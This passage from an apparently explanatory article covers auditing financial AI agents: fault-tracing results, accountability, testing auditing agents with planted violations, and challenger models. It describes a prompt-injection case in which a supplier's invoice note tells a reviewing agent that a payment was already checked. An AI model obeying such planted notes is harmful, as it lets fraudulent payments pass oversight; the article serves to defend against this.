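| Transfers, with checks by a model as well | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The researchers designed both the records and the faults, so a high score is unsurprising, and they have yet to test the method on production systems. Their test of removing the links between inputs and outputs is more informative. Without the links, the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%, so an office that can't record everything should probably start with them. The overhead is small, at about 524 bytes per record and well under a millisecond for the fixed checks, though checks by a model take longer.

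Finding the faulty step does not show who is responsible. In the example, that person could be whoever chose the summarising software, the owner who let the agent save notes from emails, or the clerk who confirmed the payment.

### Who audits an auditing agent?

An auditor with millions of records to examine may well use an agent too. *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job.

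An auditing agent needs controls much like those it examines. It should be able to read the logs but not change them, and its administrator should not also run the payment agents. Its evidence includes text from outsiders, such as invoices and emails, so a dishonest supplier could add a note to an invoice telling any reviewing agent that someone has already checked the payment.

COSO points out that monitoring systems need monitoring too. In one of its examples, software that looked for duplicate vendor records stopped finding matches when new records arrived in a local currency format. An audit team can test its agent by planting known violations in a copy of the records. If the agent reports 46 of 50, it missed 8% of the planted cases. The team should also examine some of the records the agent passed, because real violations may look different from the planted ones.

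A second model could check the first. Financial Executives International's *FEI Releases "AI Framework"* (2026) describes a framework for companies' internal controls that includes comparing an AI system with an independent "challenger" model. But the two models may make the same errors, as agents 1 and 2 might.

The audit firm remains responsible for its evidence. CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* explains that auditors must evaluate the relevance and reliability of information they obtain or process with technology-based tools. The PCAOB inspects the firms and selects individual audits to review based on risk, according to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*.

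Inspectors may eventually use agents as well. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) reports that the PCAOB has set up an advisory council whose subjects include automation and AI in inspections. If the company, its auditor and the inspector used similar models, all three could miss the same false invoice. People at each level should therefore trace some payments themselves, starting from the bank's records and the original bill.
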